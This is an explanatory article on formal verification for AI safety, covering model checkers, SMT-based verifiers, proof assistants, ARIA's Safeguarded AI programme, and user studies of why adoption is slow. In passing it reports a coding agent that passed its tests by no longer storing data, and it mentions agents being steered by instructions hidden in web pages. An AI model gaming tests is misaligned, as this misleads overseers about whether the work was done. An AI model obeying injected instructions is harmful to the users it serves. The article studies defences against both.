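# Usability and the adoption of formal methods in AI safety work

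## What formal methods are and why AI safety researchers want them

Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and checking or proving properties of it. Engineers have applied them to compilers, operating systems, cryptographic code and the protocols that keep networked computers in agreement. The idea is nearly as old as programming. *QED at Large* (Ringer et al., 2020), a survey of the field, traces pen-and-paper proofs about programs back to 1949 and the first software for building proofs to the early 1970s.

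Formal methods are attractive because a proof covers every input its assumptions allow, while a test covers only the inputs somebody picked. CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs of correctness, shows that this can matter in practice. Researchers who tested compilers on randomly generated programs found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Ringer and colleagues report that the same testing found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert.

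AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, especially want such coverage because an AI system that searches hard for a way to reach its goal is likely to settle on one the tests don't cover. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that sped up a database sixfold by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests.

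### A spending limit and the test that misses the fault

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy things through a spending service. The service has a limit of 100 and keeps a running total, `spent`, which is currently 60. It handles each request in two steps, a check and a payment. The check reads `spent`, adds the amount requested and compares the sum with the limit. The payment releases the money and adds the amount to `spent`.

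The company's rule that `spent ≤ 100` is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. It is also an invariant, meaning it must hold in every state the system can reach.

A tester sends a service a request for 30, which raises its total from 60 to 90. The tester sends another request for 30, and the service computes 120 and refuses. The test passes, and the code looks right. But if two requests for 30 arrive together when the total is 60, the service can read 60 and compute 90 for each, then approve both, bringing the total to 120.

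Two requests of two steps each can interleave in six ways. The limit holds in the two where one request finishes before the other begins, and fails in the four where both checks come before either payment. A tester could still send pairs of requests all afternoon without seeing the limit fail, because the check and payment are a tiny fraction of a second apart and real requests seldom land in that gap. *Conceptual Overview*, which opens the Learn TLA+ tutorial on the specification language TLA+, works through almost the same fault with two bank transfers that overdraw an account. It adds that if a programmer puts in a lock and the failures stop, testing cannot settle whether the fault is gone or only rarer.

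### What a model checker does

A model checker is a program that explores the reachable states of a model and reports any that break the specification. The engineer has to supply the model, the property to check, and some bounds on size. The model defines the variables, their starting values, the possible steps, and which steps can interrupt which. For the spending service, a model with one total and two requests is enough.

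From the starting state the checker takes every possible step, then every possible step from each result, until it finds no new states. It needs no luck with timing, since the model contains only the order of events. Here it returns a counterexample, a concrete run or input that breaks the specification:

| Step | Event | `spent` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 60 |
| 1 | Request A reads 60, computes 90, gets approval | 60 |
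| 2 | Request B reads 60, computes 90, gets approval | 60 |
| 3 | The service pays A | 90 |
| 4 | The service pays B | 120 |

An engineer who has never seen a line of logic can follow that table and replay it against the real service.

A clean result applies only within the bounds of the check. A typical check in Learn TLA+ covers three accounts, up to ten dollars in each, and two transfers, so it would miss an error that needs a fourth account. The tutorial defends small bounds from experience, saying that most design errors show up in very small models and that a system that works with 3 workers will probably work with 25. Some tools print the bound beside the verdict. For example, *Formal*, a property checker for code that AI agents work on, reports that a rule in a puzzle about filling two jugs "held in every state up to depth 10 (16 states)".

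A second limit is that engineers write a TLA+ model separately from the program, so a programmer can later write code that doesn't match the model. Other checkers analyze the program itself, usually by unrolling its loops to a fixed depth.

### What a proof of the repaired code requires

The obvious fix is a lock that only one request can hold at a time. A request must take the lock before its check and may release it only after payment or refusal. A model checker will pass this design for two requests, or for five, but showing that the limit holds for any number of requests of any size takes a proof. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) uses the rule that warehouse stock never falls below zero to distinguish exploring a model's states from proving that an operation keeps the rule true for every allowed input.

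The usual route is induction. The prover shows that the rule holds at the start, and that any step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. Tried directly on `spent ≤ 100`, this fails, although the repaired code is correct. The induction lets the prover assume only that the total is at most 100, so the total might be 90 with a request for 30 already approved, and paying it would give 120. The service can never get into that state, but the rule on its own does not exclude it. Somebody has to think of a stronger statement that does:

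- `spent ≤ 100`;
- at most one request holds the lock;
- any request for an amount `a` that has approval but no payment yet holds the lock, and `spent + a ≤ 100`.

The proof now works. At the start, the total is 60 and no request has approval. The check grants approval only when `spent + a ≤ 100`, which makes the last clause true. No other request can change the total between approval and payment, because it would need the lock. When the service pays, the new total is `spent + a`, which the last clause guarantees is at most 100. Most of the thinking went into finding the three clauses, and a machine can do the remaining routine checks.

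How much of it the machine does depends on the tool. An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, tries to prove annotated code correct by calling a solver. The programmer supplies the annotations, logical statements attached to the code. A precondition states what must be true before a function runs, a postcondition what will be true after it, and a loop invariant what stays true on every pass through a loop. The verifier turns code and annotations into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data true together. It searches for a failure. For the payment step, the question is whether any whole numbers satisfy all of these:

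`spent ≤ 100`, `spent + a ≤ 100`, `new = spent + a`, `new > 100`

None do, so the step is safe. If we remove the second formula, as if the programmer had forgotten the check, the solver can return `spent = 60`, `a = 41` as a counterexample. Sometimes the solver returns nothing and keeps running. The LessWrong essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls this a weakness of SMT solvers, because the user can't tell what a stall is evidence of. The property may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove, so the user has to guess at another annotation or another way to phrase the formula.

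In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person builds a proof step by step and the machine checks it. The person supplies the definitions, the statement to prove and the argument, usually as a script of commands like "use induction on the number of requests". Ringer and colleagues use the term "proof assistant" only for tools whose proofs can be checked by a small program called the kernel, and they treat Dafny and the SMT solver Z3 as a separate family. The extra work lets people prove broader properties. Lorica gives the example of lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, with a proof that compressing and then decompressing returns the original data, for any data and any compression setting.

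### What a proof leaves to trust

Every proof rests on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold, including the checker, the model of the machine and the assumptions. In the spending service, the proof assumes that the lock works and that no other code writes to `spent`. It also assumes ordinary arithmetic, which many machines do not follow. If the machine uses signed 32-bit integers that wrap around, adding a request for 2,147,483,600 to a total of 60 gives a negative sum, and the request passes the check because the sum is below 100.

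An automated verifier normally trusts its solver, so a bug in the solver could make the verifier accept a false claim. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used AI agents to build verified checkers for the certificates that solvers produce with their answers. This removed the solver Z3 from the trusted base of the verifier Verus for the Rust packages evaluated.

Whatever checker people use, they still have to trust the specification. The LessWrong essay separates two ways for software to go wrong: a gap between the specification and the program, and a gap between the world and the specification. Proof closes only the first. The rule `spent ≤ 100` does not stop the agent from buying through a second account, and a service that refused every request would satisfy it. If the engineer left the payment step out of the model by mistake, the total would stay at 60 and the rule would pass. The specification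 would then be vacuous, meaning that it holds without constraining the behaviour it is meant to govern. Catching these problems requires validation, which is judging whether a specification captures what people want, as opposed to proving that it holds.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying formal methods to AI systems as a whole, under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification does the same for which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

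In the spending example, the world model is the description of the requests, the lock and the total, the safety specification is `spent ≤ 100`, and the verifier is whichever tool checks the induction. This is about the easiest case possible. An AI system that balanced a power grid would need a world model that included physics, weather and human demand, and a specification that tolerated some risk, such as a ceiling on the probability of a blackout. The guarantee would hold only as far as the model matched the grid, and critics doubt that anyone can write adequate models for the threats that matter most.

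The best-known attempt to build the machinery is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so win agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026 the plan had changed because, according to Ammann in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building proof tools, and focused its demonstrations on cybersecurity first.

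Neither reason is that proof failed, but the programme has moved to a field where specifications are comparatively easy to write. Ammann also expects that, as AI agents take over finding proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit.

### Three targets

"Verifying AI" can mean at least three different things, and the prospects for each differ a great deal.

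The software around a model is ordinary code, such as the servers that hold the model's weights, the sandbox that confines an agent, and the encryption on the connection. The properties to be proved are ordinary too, for instance that no input can make a program write outside its own memory. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a strategy for protecting AI models from hostile states that combines formal methods with strict partitioning and one-way data links. Formal methods can also be applied to the software that runs agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had an AI model formalise the company's kit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of code changes fixing bugs and timing faults. They say the bugs were real, but that a run like this does not yet show whether the code is correct.

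**An agent's permitted actions.** This kind of property limits what an agent can do, whatever the model inside it proposes. *FCP* (2026) presents a method for checking what language models produce. Developers write the logic that decides which of an agent's tool calls will run, then translate it into a circuit description that a checker can analyse. They treat the model's proposal as a free input, which means it can take any value. A proof then covers every call the model could make, including one prompted by instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. If the logic at first lets every call through, the counterexample shows which guard is missing. The spending limit is a property of this kind, and once it is proved for every request, it holds whether the agent is careful, careless or hostile. The LessWrong essay sketches a stricter arrangement, in which an AI's code may run only if the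 AI can prove that it meets a specification written by its overseers.

**The trained network.** Here the property concerns the learned weights. Researchers have worked most on robustness, which means that the network assigns the same label to a given image x and to every input x′ within a small distance ε of it. A speaker at the Topos Institute in May 2025 said that proof assistants cannot handle such claims directly because networks are enormous, they have no individually meaningful parts to reason about, and even writing the property down is painful. Researchers have used specialised provers on the problem since about 2016. The LessWrong essay calls the whole approach a nonstarter for large language models, citing a 2024 attempt on a toy problem in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the model's width. Guaranteeing the spending limit this way would require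 proving that no prompt can lead the model to request more than the limit.

### Usability and four explanations

Much of this machinery has existed for decades, but most programmers have never used it, and poor usability may be one reason. The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018) defines usability as how far particular users can reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". ISO notes that this is broader than ease of use, and that it describes the outcome of using a product, not a feature of the product. The same proof assistant may therefore be usable for a logician who has three years but not for an engineer who has a week. A verifier that anyone can run with one click also has poor usability if its users misunderstand what it has proved.

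Other accounts put the blame elsewhere. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, the cost of using the tools that exist, and verified code that nobody then adopts. Four explanations cover most of the argument as it bears on AI safety:

- The tools are too hard to use, so engineers who have something worth proving give up or never start.
- Proof costs more than it returns, even for people who know the tools well.
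- The properties that matter for AI, such as honesty or harmlessness, cannot be stated precisely enough to prove.
- AI now does the proving, as when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, so the old difficulty is passing.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies. Better interfaces and training would help if the tools are the obstacle, but would do little for an engineer whose employer loses money on each proof. Cheap proofs from AI would address the cost, but engineers would still have the problem of stating the right property to prove.

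## The view that the tools are too hard to use

People who blame usability complain that researchers spent decades making provers and model checkers more powerful but put far less effort into studying how people use them. In *The Human in Formal Methods*, Krishnamurthi and Nelson accept that large companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft use formal methods more than they used to. But they argue that this growth will not last unless researchers attend to the people as well as the techniques, and they give teaching as much weight as interfaces.

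Their own tools are model finders, which take a description of a system and return examples that fit it. They and their colleagues ran two experiments that a designer working from intuition would have had no reason to try. In the first, the smallest examples did not necessarily help students, even though a small example seems obviously easier to understand than a large one. The second, with paid volunteers online, suggested that people understood more when the tool added a little information to its output.

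One likely reason for the neglect of usability is that people who build formal methods tools often prefer working on new features to improving the interface. *Usability Issues in Formal Methods*, a set of slides from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, makes this point.

The complaint is old. Kadoda (2000), in *A Cognitive Dimensions view of the differences between designers and users*, followed up an earlier questionnaire about 27 theorem provers, answered mostly by the tools' own developers. The follow-up sought to pair a designer with a user of the same tool. Only three pairs replied, and they differed on 25%, 39% and 47% of the questions, counting blank answers. All three designers said their tool let people sketch a proof in outline, and all three users said it did not. Three pairs are too few to prove much, and Kadoda suspected that a better sample might not exist,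 because more of these tools might be unused than in use.

Beckert and Grebing, in *Interactive Theorem Proving*, explained the difficulty by treating the user and the prover as two systems, each with its own state. The user has a rough plan of the proof and a simplified picture of how far the prover has got. When the user starts an automatic search, the prover applies rules until it can go no further, and the user must then match the result to that picture. This goes wrong if the prover has applied so many rules that the user no longer recognises the problem, or if the result is not what the user expected from the plan. The researchers watched nine people use KeY, a prover for Java programs. Some said that when the automatic search went too far, they would cut the proof back to a point they understood and continue by hand, discarding logically sound steps.

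### Watching people write proofs

For *QED in Context* (2025), Shi, Torczon and colleagues watched 30 people work for about an hour each, half of them using Rocq and half Lean. The participants shared their screens and explained what they were doing as they worked on their own projects, and the researchers interrupted with questions. Most participants were doctoral students or academics. The Rocq users had a median of four years' experience and the Lean users had two.

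Eighteen of the 30 participants knew which step they wanted to take next but had trouble getting the tool to take it. One, who needed Rocq to replace n − 0 with n, tried four versions of the command in 30 seconds before Rocq accepted one, then tried five more commands in 40 seconds to prove that n equals n − 0. Another spent the whole session on what they called "nonsense" before reaching a mathematically interesting question. A third participant estimated that they spent half their time working out why Rocq would not do something obvious.

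Participants complained openly about error messages in 11 sessions. One participant could not apply a previously proved lemma in Rocq, even though it looked identical to the goal on the screen. This happened because Rocq was converting true-or-false values into logical statements in two incompatible ways, and the display hid both conversions.

Some of the struggle was useful. Fourteen participants discovered mid-proof that they needed to change the statement they were proving, in two cases because Rocq or Lean had reduced it to a goal that was plainly false. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts using the automated verifiers F\* and Verus, found much the same. It cites an earlier month-long study of Coq users, who had to rewrite their first definitions or specifications in more than 75% of proof attempts. An easier tool would not remove that work, nor should it, because finding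 errors in the specification is one of the main reasons to attempt a proof.

The people in these studies had already survived the beginning. Juhošová, Zaidman and Cockx, in *Pinpointing the Learning Obstacles of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, surveyed 41 computer science students at Delft just after a two-week introduction to the proof assistant Agda, for which the researchers estimate about 20 hours of study. The students could list up to five obstacles and rate each from 1, a minor inconvenience, to 10, which meant that it stopped them altogether. They supplied 99 usable entries:

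| Obstacle | Entries | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, editor, documentation and error messages | 45 | 5.73 |
| Agda's syntax and other odd design choices | 27 | 4.85 |
| Complex theory | 12 | 4.58 |
| Unfamiliar concepts | 9 | 5.00 |
| No apparent relevance to their work | 6 | 4.83 |

Error messages alone accounted for 13 entries, with a mean severity of 7.08. The researchers give the example of a beginner who writes `(a, b)` where Agda requires a space before the comma. Agda reports that it could not parse the left-hand side, with a remark about the operators in the grammar but no mention of the missing space. The editor also removes the colouring from the whole file, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

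Nearly three quarters of the entries are about the software and its design, and only about a fifth are about the mathematics. That is encouraging, since a developer with time and money can fix an installer. But 20 hours is enough time to encounter the installer and the error messages and may be too little to reach the hardest theory, so a longer course might produce a larger share of entries about the mathematics.

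### The ETH Zurich interviews

*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) gives the fullest account of experienced users' complaints. The three researchers, who work at ETH Zurich, studied people who prove programs correct with automated verifiers or proof assistants. They approached 56 people, mainly through professional contacts and referrals, and interviewed 30 from 17 institutions for about an hour each. Fourteen interviewees were students, mostly doctoral, 13 were senior researchers, and three called themselves software developers or proof engineers. Only nine worked in industry, but 27 of the interviews covered a project at or with a company.

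Each person described a proof that had succeeded and one that had failed, then said which parts of the work were hardest and what kept others from taking it up. The researchers left one interview out of the analysis because the person had too little experience. They labelled passages in the other 29 transcripts, grouped the labels into themes, and counted how many people had raised each problem:

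| Problem | Interviewees, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Verification runs slowly | 16 |
| It is hard to communicate with people who are not experts | 15 |
| The tools are immature | 13 |
| The learning curve is steep | 12 |
| Carrying out the proof is among the hardest parts | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain | 12 |
| The tools need more automation | 10 |
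| Automated verifiers are black boxes | 9 |
| Proofs are unstable | 8 |

These are counts of the people who raised each subject in an open conversation. Someone who never mentioned instability may still suffer from it, so the gap between 19 and 16 is not meaningful. The complaints about speed also came from people who use automated verifiers, as 26 of the 30 participants do.

Nine people said that verification requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. This is harder to fix than missing documentation, because an engineer can be very good at programming without having practiced thinking this way.

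Slowness matters because people work by trial and error. One interviewee got annoyed after ten seconds, and another called waiting more than 30 seconds for useful feedback "unbearable". The participant in Shi and colleagues' study who was struggling with an obvious fact about n − 0 made nine attempts in 70 seconds. At 30 seconds an attempt, the same nine attempts would have taken four and a half minutes.

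People also described many smaller problems with immature tools. Nine had changed their code because the verifier did not support a programming language feature, such as floating-point numbers. Five complained about the documentation or stressed how much they needed it. One warned that engineers who hit a barrier with a new method go back to the one they know.

Several of the interviewees' complaints have little to do with tools. Ten people mentioned the balance of costs and benefits, which is a separate explanation for slow adoption, and seven said that some requirements are hard to express formally. Brugger and colleagues grouped the complaints into five barriers: cost, the effort of writing specifications and annotations, expertise, the mixed effects of automation, and proof maintenance. Better tools could ease the last four, but people would still have to decide what a program should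 do.

### Why a failed proof is hard to diagnose

When a test fails, the programmer has an input and a wrong output to look at. A failed proof may leave the user with much less. Suppose an automated verifier reports that it cannot prove the spending rule for the service described earlier, in which an AI agent may spend up to 100. Any of four things could be wrong:

| Fault | What happened | Remedy |
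|---|---|---|
| Code | The programmer forgot to check the limit | Add the check |
| Specification | Somebody typed the limit as 10 | Correct the rule |
| Annotation | The invariant does not mention the lock | Add the missing clause |
| Solver | Everything is right, but the sum now includes a currency conversion and the solver gives up | Supply a hint or split up the proof |

The message can be the same in all four cases, but only the forgotten check would let the agent overspend. An engineer who has seen the solver fail many times may well assume that it has failed again. Verifiers let users mark a statement as assumed and move on, and an assumption left in by mistake would hide the missing check.

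For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users, all of whom had worked on projects of more than 500 lines. One described a less experienced user who had written a method to multiply a price by a percentage. Neither input could be negative, so the result could not be negative either, but Dafny reported that it could not prove this and gave no reason.

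The user guessed that Dafny could not infer the percentage's range after the code divided it by 100, and added an assertion that the resulting fraction lay between 0 and 1. The assertion was true, but the proof still failed because Dafny also needed the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. SMT solvers handle sums of unknowns reliably but often need extra facts to reason about their products. Once the user stated this fact, the proof succeeded. The specification also failed to require that the discounted price be no higher than the original. Dafny did not report this omission because nothing in the specification was false.

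One of the 14 participants summed up the situation as "Who's wrong, you or Dafny?" A person interviewed by Brugger and colleagues listed more possible causes, including the tool, the solver and the program, and said it was hard to tell which was at fault. Users usually look for the cause much as they would debug with print statements. They add assertions at intermediate points to see which ones Dafny accepts, or temporarily assume a fact to see whether the rest would follow from it. One participant recalled needing 50 assertions at a single point.

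Counterexamples should help when a proof fails, since a genuine one shows that the program violates its specification. Ten of the interviewees in the ETH study said they found counterexamples useful in debugging or would like to have them. Dafny can produce them, but only one of Mugnier and colleagues' 14 participants reported using the feature. That participant said it takes experience to tell a genuine counterexample from one that appears only because the solver has too little information about the objects involved.

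Eleven of the 14 insisted on a proof that the tool had checked. The other three sometimes trusted their own code when a proof became too demanding. That may be sensible for a function that has run for years, but it is poor practice for code that guards an AI agent.

### How automation removes control

Ten of the interviewees in the ETH study wanted more automation or complained of its absence, while seven said they had to guide the automation they had and five wanted finer control over it. Brugger and colleagues call automation "both a blessing and a curse". Both the benefit and the difficulty arise because an automated verifier gives the solver a large collection of facts and leaves it to find the relevant ones. When the solver succeeds, the user does not have to write pages of routine argument, but when it fails, the user has to influence a search they cannot see.

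Users guide the solver indirectly by hiding definitions from it, breaking a proof into smaller lemmas, or rewriting a formula in a form it handles better. One interviewee explained that a solver given too many facts can no longer prove that one plus one is two. Deciding what to hide requires knowledge of the solver, which the automation was supposed to make unnecessary. One of the Dafny users had come to want the tool to be "as stupid as possible", preferring to spell everything out so that each step would be easy to check.

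A proof assistant avoids some of this by displaying the known facts and the remaining goal at every step. Two professors who used Dafny envied this display, and one said that Dafny users need to keep a perfect model of its hidden context in their heads. But a display can also show too much. One Rocq user whom Shi and colleagues watched had 44 lines of variables and assumptions on the screen, only a few of which mattered. Another had let Rocq expand definitions automatically at the start of a project, until single goals ran to more than 30 lines. Showing too little or too much can therefore cause Beckert and Grebing's gap between the user's picture and the prover's state.

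Users also differ in the help they want. Mugnier and colleagues divided their participants into people who came to software from formal methods and software engineers who took up verification for a project. When a proof failed, the first group often wanted to find the root cause, while the engineers might prefer a suggested fix that let them move on. The first group called Dafny simple, and one of them had learned it "on the fly". The engineers complained of a steep learning curve and sometimes struggled to see what the effort was for. Dafny's usability therefore depends on who is using it, as the ISO definition implies. Brugger and colleagues recommend tools that are easy to start with and allow detailed control later, and say that no current tool does both.

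### Proofs that stop passing

A finished proof may need repair when the code, the specification or the tool changes. This work is called proof maintenance, and some of it is unavoidable. If the company redesigned the spending service so that several requests could reserve money at once, the clause requiring that at most one request holds the lock would no longer describe the system, and somebody would have to think of a new invariant.

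Proof instability is harder to accept. A proof that used to pass fails after a small or unrelated change, although the statement is still true. The solver searches by rules of thumb and stops at a limit on time or resources, so an extra fact can send it down a different path that may be too long to finish. Statements about every request or every account make this worse, because the solver also uses rules of thumb to pick which cases to try, and each case can add new facts.

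One of the Dafny users said that all the proofs stopped working when they passed one more element in the program's state. Others had seen proofs break after an update to Dafny or the solver Z3, or just from running them on another machine. One had spent a month restructuring a project to deal with the problem. Another found it "soul crushing" to go back to work they had thought was finished.

Three of the 14 participants had never encountered an unstable proof, which Mugnier and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of what they were proving. If that is right, a newcomer can finish a tutorial and a small project without seeing the problem, and discover it only after months of work. One participant, who had written more than 10,000 lines of Dafny, was not confident that the approach would have worked on a project twice the size.

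Experienced users have found ways to reduce the risk. Some set a low limit on the solver's effort so that fragile proofs fail early. Others have Dafny check assertions one at a time, or keep methods and lemmas small. Keeping methods small adds work, because each one needs its own specification and reorganising the code then means updating more of them. Participants also said that Dafny had improved over the years and that instability was manageable for people who structured their proofs carefully.

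Proofs written in proof assistants also need maintenance, and 13 of the 30 people whom Shi and colleagues observed were concerned about it. Lean has a command, `simp`, that simplifies a goal using whatever known facts apply, and a stricter form that uses only the facts the user lists. One participant's proof broke because a listed fact had probably been renamed, so they switched to plain `simp`, which finds names by itself. Another replaced a plain `simp` in the middle of a proof with the strict form, in case a later change to `simp` broke the steps that followed.

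Maintenance also complicates expert advice. Brugger and colleagues recommend bringing in verification early, because engineers who write code with proof in mind have an easier time later. They also report a consensus among their interviewees that verification suits code that has stopped changing. A team that starts verification early will be proving things about a design that is still changing.

Several participants in Mugnier and colleagues' study, however, said that verification made later changes easier, because a failed proof showed what a change had affected. Some had made optimisations that one said normal developers would never consider. One participant said that the benefit comes only after the first verified version is in service. Maintaining proofs may therefore be a burden early in a project but help later, in which case teams that give up early will have seen only the burden.

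### Who the studies leave out

Almost everyone in these studies was already in the field. Brugger and colleagues interviewed 30 people, 17 of whom had helped develop tools they used. Mugnier and colleagues found participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and referrals, and none were complete novices. Shi and colleagues accepted only people already working on an open-ended project, which excluded students doing coursework. The Delft students were beginners, but they were taking an elective course in functional programming, and only about 18.5% of those enrolled answered the survey.

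More recent work has reached people with less experience. *LeanSide* (2026) analysed 23 two-hour sessions with students using a system that checks proofs written in ordinary language. None of the students could have written a simple Lean proof unaided, but they were taking a course, and 22 participants had used the system before. None of these studies targeted working engineers who had looked at a verifier and decided against it, or who had never looked at one.

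Studying people who still use the tools could distort the picture in either direction. People who found the tools unbearable have left, so the studies may understate how hard the tools are to use. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants have a stake in verification and may be too optimistic about it, which makes the participants' complaints more believable. On the other hand, everyone who complained had kept using the tools. Unstable proofs did not stop these people from using Dafny, and cannot explain why an engineer has never opened it. The interviewees did say what they thought kept others away, but those were experts' opinions about people the researchers did not interview.

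*What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025) widens the sample somewhat, with 1,420 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, most of them about Dafny and Frama-C (a verifier for C programs), and a survey of 31 practitioners. It too reports steep learning curves and poor usability. Some of the people who posted the questions presumably gave up soon afterwards, which brings the data closer to the missing group, those who abandoned the tools, though everyone who posted had at least got far enough to have a question.

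*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) reports a survey of 216 professionals from Europe and North America, including some with little experience. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they found the methods useful. They also rated the known obstacles as difficult, which the researchers interpret as poor ease of use. These results are what one would expect if poor usability were holding back willing users. But people who answer a survey about formal methods are likely to be interested in them already, and they may not act on their intentions. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also note that their results agree closely with a survey published in 1993. Either the tools did not become easier to use in those 25 years, or much of the difficulty has causes other than the tools.

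The Delft survey may help explain why some people who can use a proof assistant do not plan to. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students' average agreement was 4.90 that they would put more trust in software verified with such a tool, and 5.25 that the tools are a great complement to testing. It was only 3.73 that the tools would be useful in their own future projects, and 3.95 for the critical parts of those projects. One student found it "hard to imagine writing software with Agda". Clearer error messages would do little to change such answers, because these students already trusted the proofs but doubted that they would ever need to write one.

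## The view that proof costs more than it returns

The Delft students who trusted machine-checked proofs but doubted they would ever write one may have been right about the economics. According to the economic explanation, most engineers could learn to use a verifier if they had to, but they have no reason to because tests are cheap and they can fix most bugs after release.

Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* bases this view on years of sales calls. Galois carries out formal methods projects for clients, and most of its calls don't lead to a project because nobody can find one that would help the client. In the writer's experience, engineers are mostly rational about costs and benefits, and many proposed projects aren't worth their cost. The writer rejects the theory that engineers avoid formal methods because they are uninformed, conservative or put off by poor interfaces.

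Proofs take a long time to produce useful results. When a client asks Galois what a certain sum would buy over a few months, the answer is some definitions. Galois then asks for four times as much time and eight times as much money, and most clients don't get back in touch. A few tests will probably find a few bugs within a week. The effort a proof requires is also hard to predict. When Galois verified part of Amazon's cryptographic library, it proved the main results first for fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The second proof looked almost the same but took nearly as much work as the first.

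Wayne argues in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that fully proving code is a waste of money for most of the industry, because getting from 99% correct to 100% costs far more than getting from 90% to 99%. Microsoft's IronFleet project produced 5,000 lines of verified Dafny in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. Wayne contrasts this with Cleanroom, a method built on documentation and intensive code review, which reportedly leaves fewer than one bug per thousand lines without slowing teams down.

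The economic view has some historical support. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, recalls the old argument that programs could not grow much larger without formal methods, because any bug might bring a system down. Programs grew anyway, and Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proof, asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions had turned out false.

Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) reply in *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* that major software failures have cost enough over 40 years to justify verification. But the total cost is a weak argument for any particular proof, because cheaper methods might have prevented the same failures. Wayne thinks slightly better testing would have prevented most outages in distributed systems.

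### The 1979 argument that nobody would read the proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was "bound to fail". They began with how mathematicians come to trust a theorem. Colleagues look for mistakes in the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. Even then errors can last, as in Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, which stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

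"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that program verifications can't earn trust as mathematical proofs do, by being read and discussed by colleagues, because they are too long, shallow and dull. In its example, a programmer feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof, which no colleague would ever read. The paper argues that an unread proof is worthless even when the stakes are high, as in air traffic control. It adds that real specifications change daily or hourly, and that there is no reason to expect a proof to survive a one-line change.

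Proof assistants address much of this old criticism, since the kernel checks every step and nobody has to read the proof to trust it. People still have to read the theorem and the specification, so the criticism keeps some force. The Galois writer has not studied the formal model that defines correctness for seL4, a famous verified operating system component, and guesses that most of its users haven't either and rely on hearing that somebody verified it.

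Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), an AI-written summary of a reassessment by Ivan Gavran, considers how well a 1979 paper's objections to formal verification have held up. According to the summary, AI has weakened the claim that automatic verification is out of reach, but the translation of informal requirements into a formal specification is still unverified, and reliability still depends on economic trade-offs, peer review and layers of defence. The summary also criticises the 1979 paper for considering only full verification and ignoring partial uses of formal methods that take less effort.

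### What seL4 and CompCert cost

De Millo and colleagues could point out that nobody had yet verified a working system. Thirty years later, Klein and colleagues (2009) reported a complete proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. It has about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the fullest accounts of the effort:

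| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing seL4 | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Correctness proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Later security proofs | 4.1 |
| Estimated correctness proof for another such kernel | 6 |

People often quote 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, the blogger microkerneldude (2025) objects that the first figure includes work on reusable tools and the second includes software-generated proofs. People wrote 165,000 lines by hand, about 19 for every line of C.

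The seL4 kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code, and the team expected a repeat to cost $127. The 2014 paper compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification that requires less than seL4's proof provides. (The 2009 paper printed $10,000, which the 2014 paper corrects as a typing error.) Proof looks cheap for a company that must have such a certificate, but for everyone else the relevant comparison is with ordinary development, which a standard estimating tool put at 4 person-years. Even a repeat of seL4 would take twice that effort, at 8 person-years for the kernel and proof.

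The money spent on verification improved the kernel. Student projects and work on porting it to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the implementation before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered 144 more.

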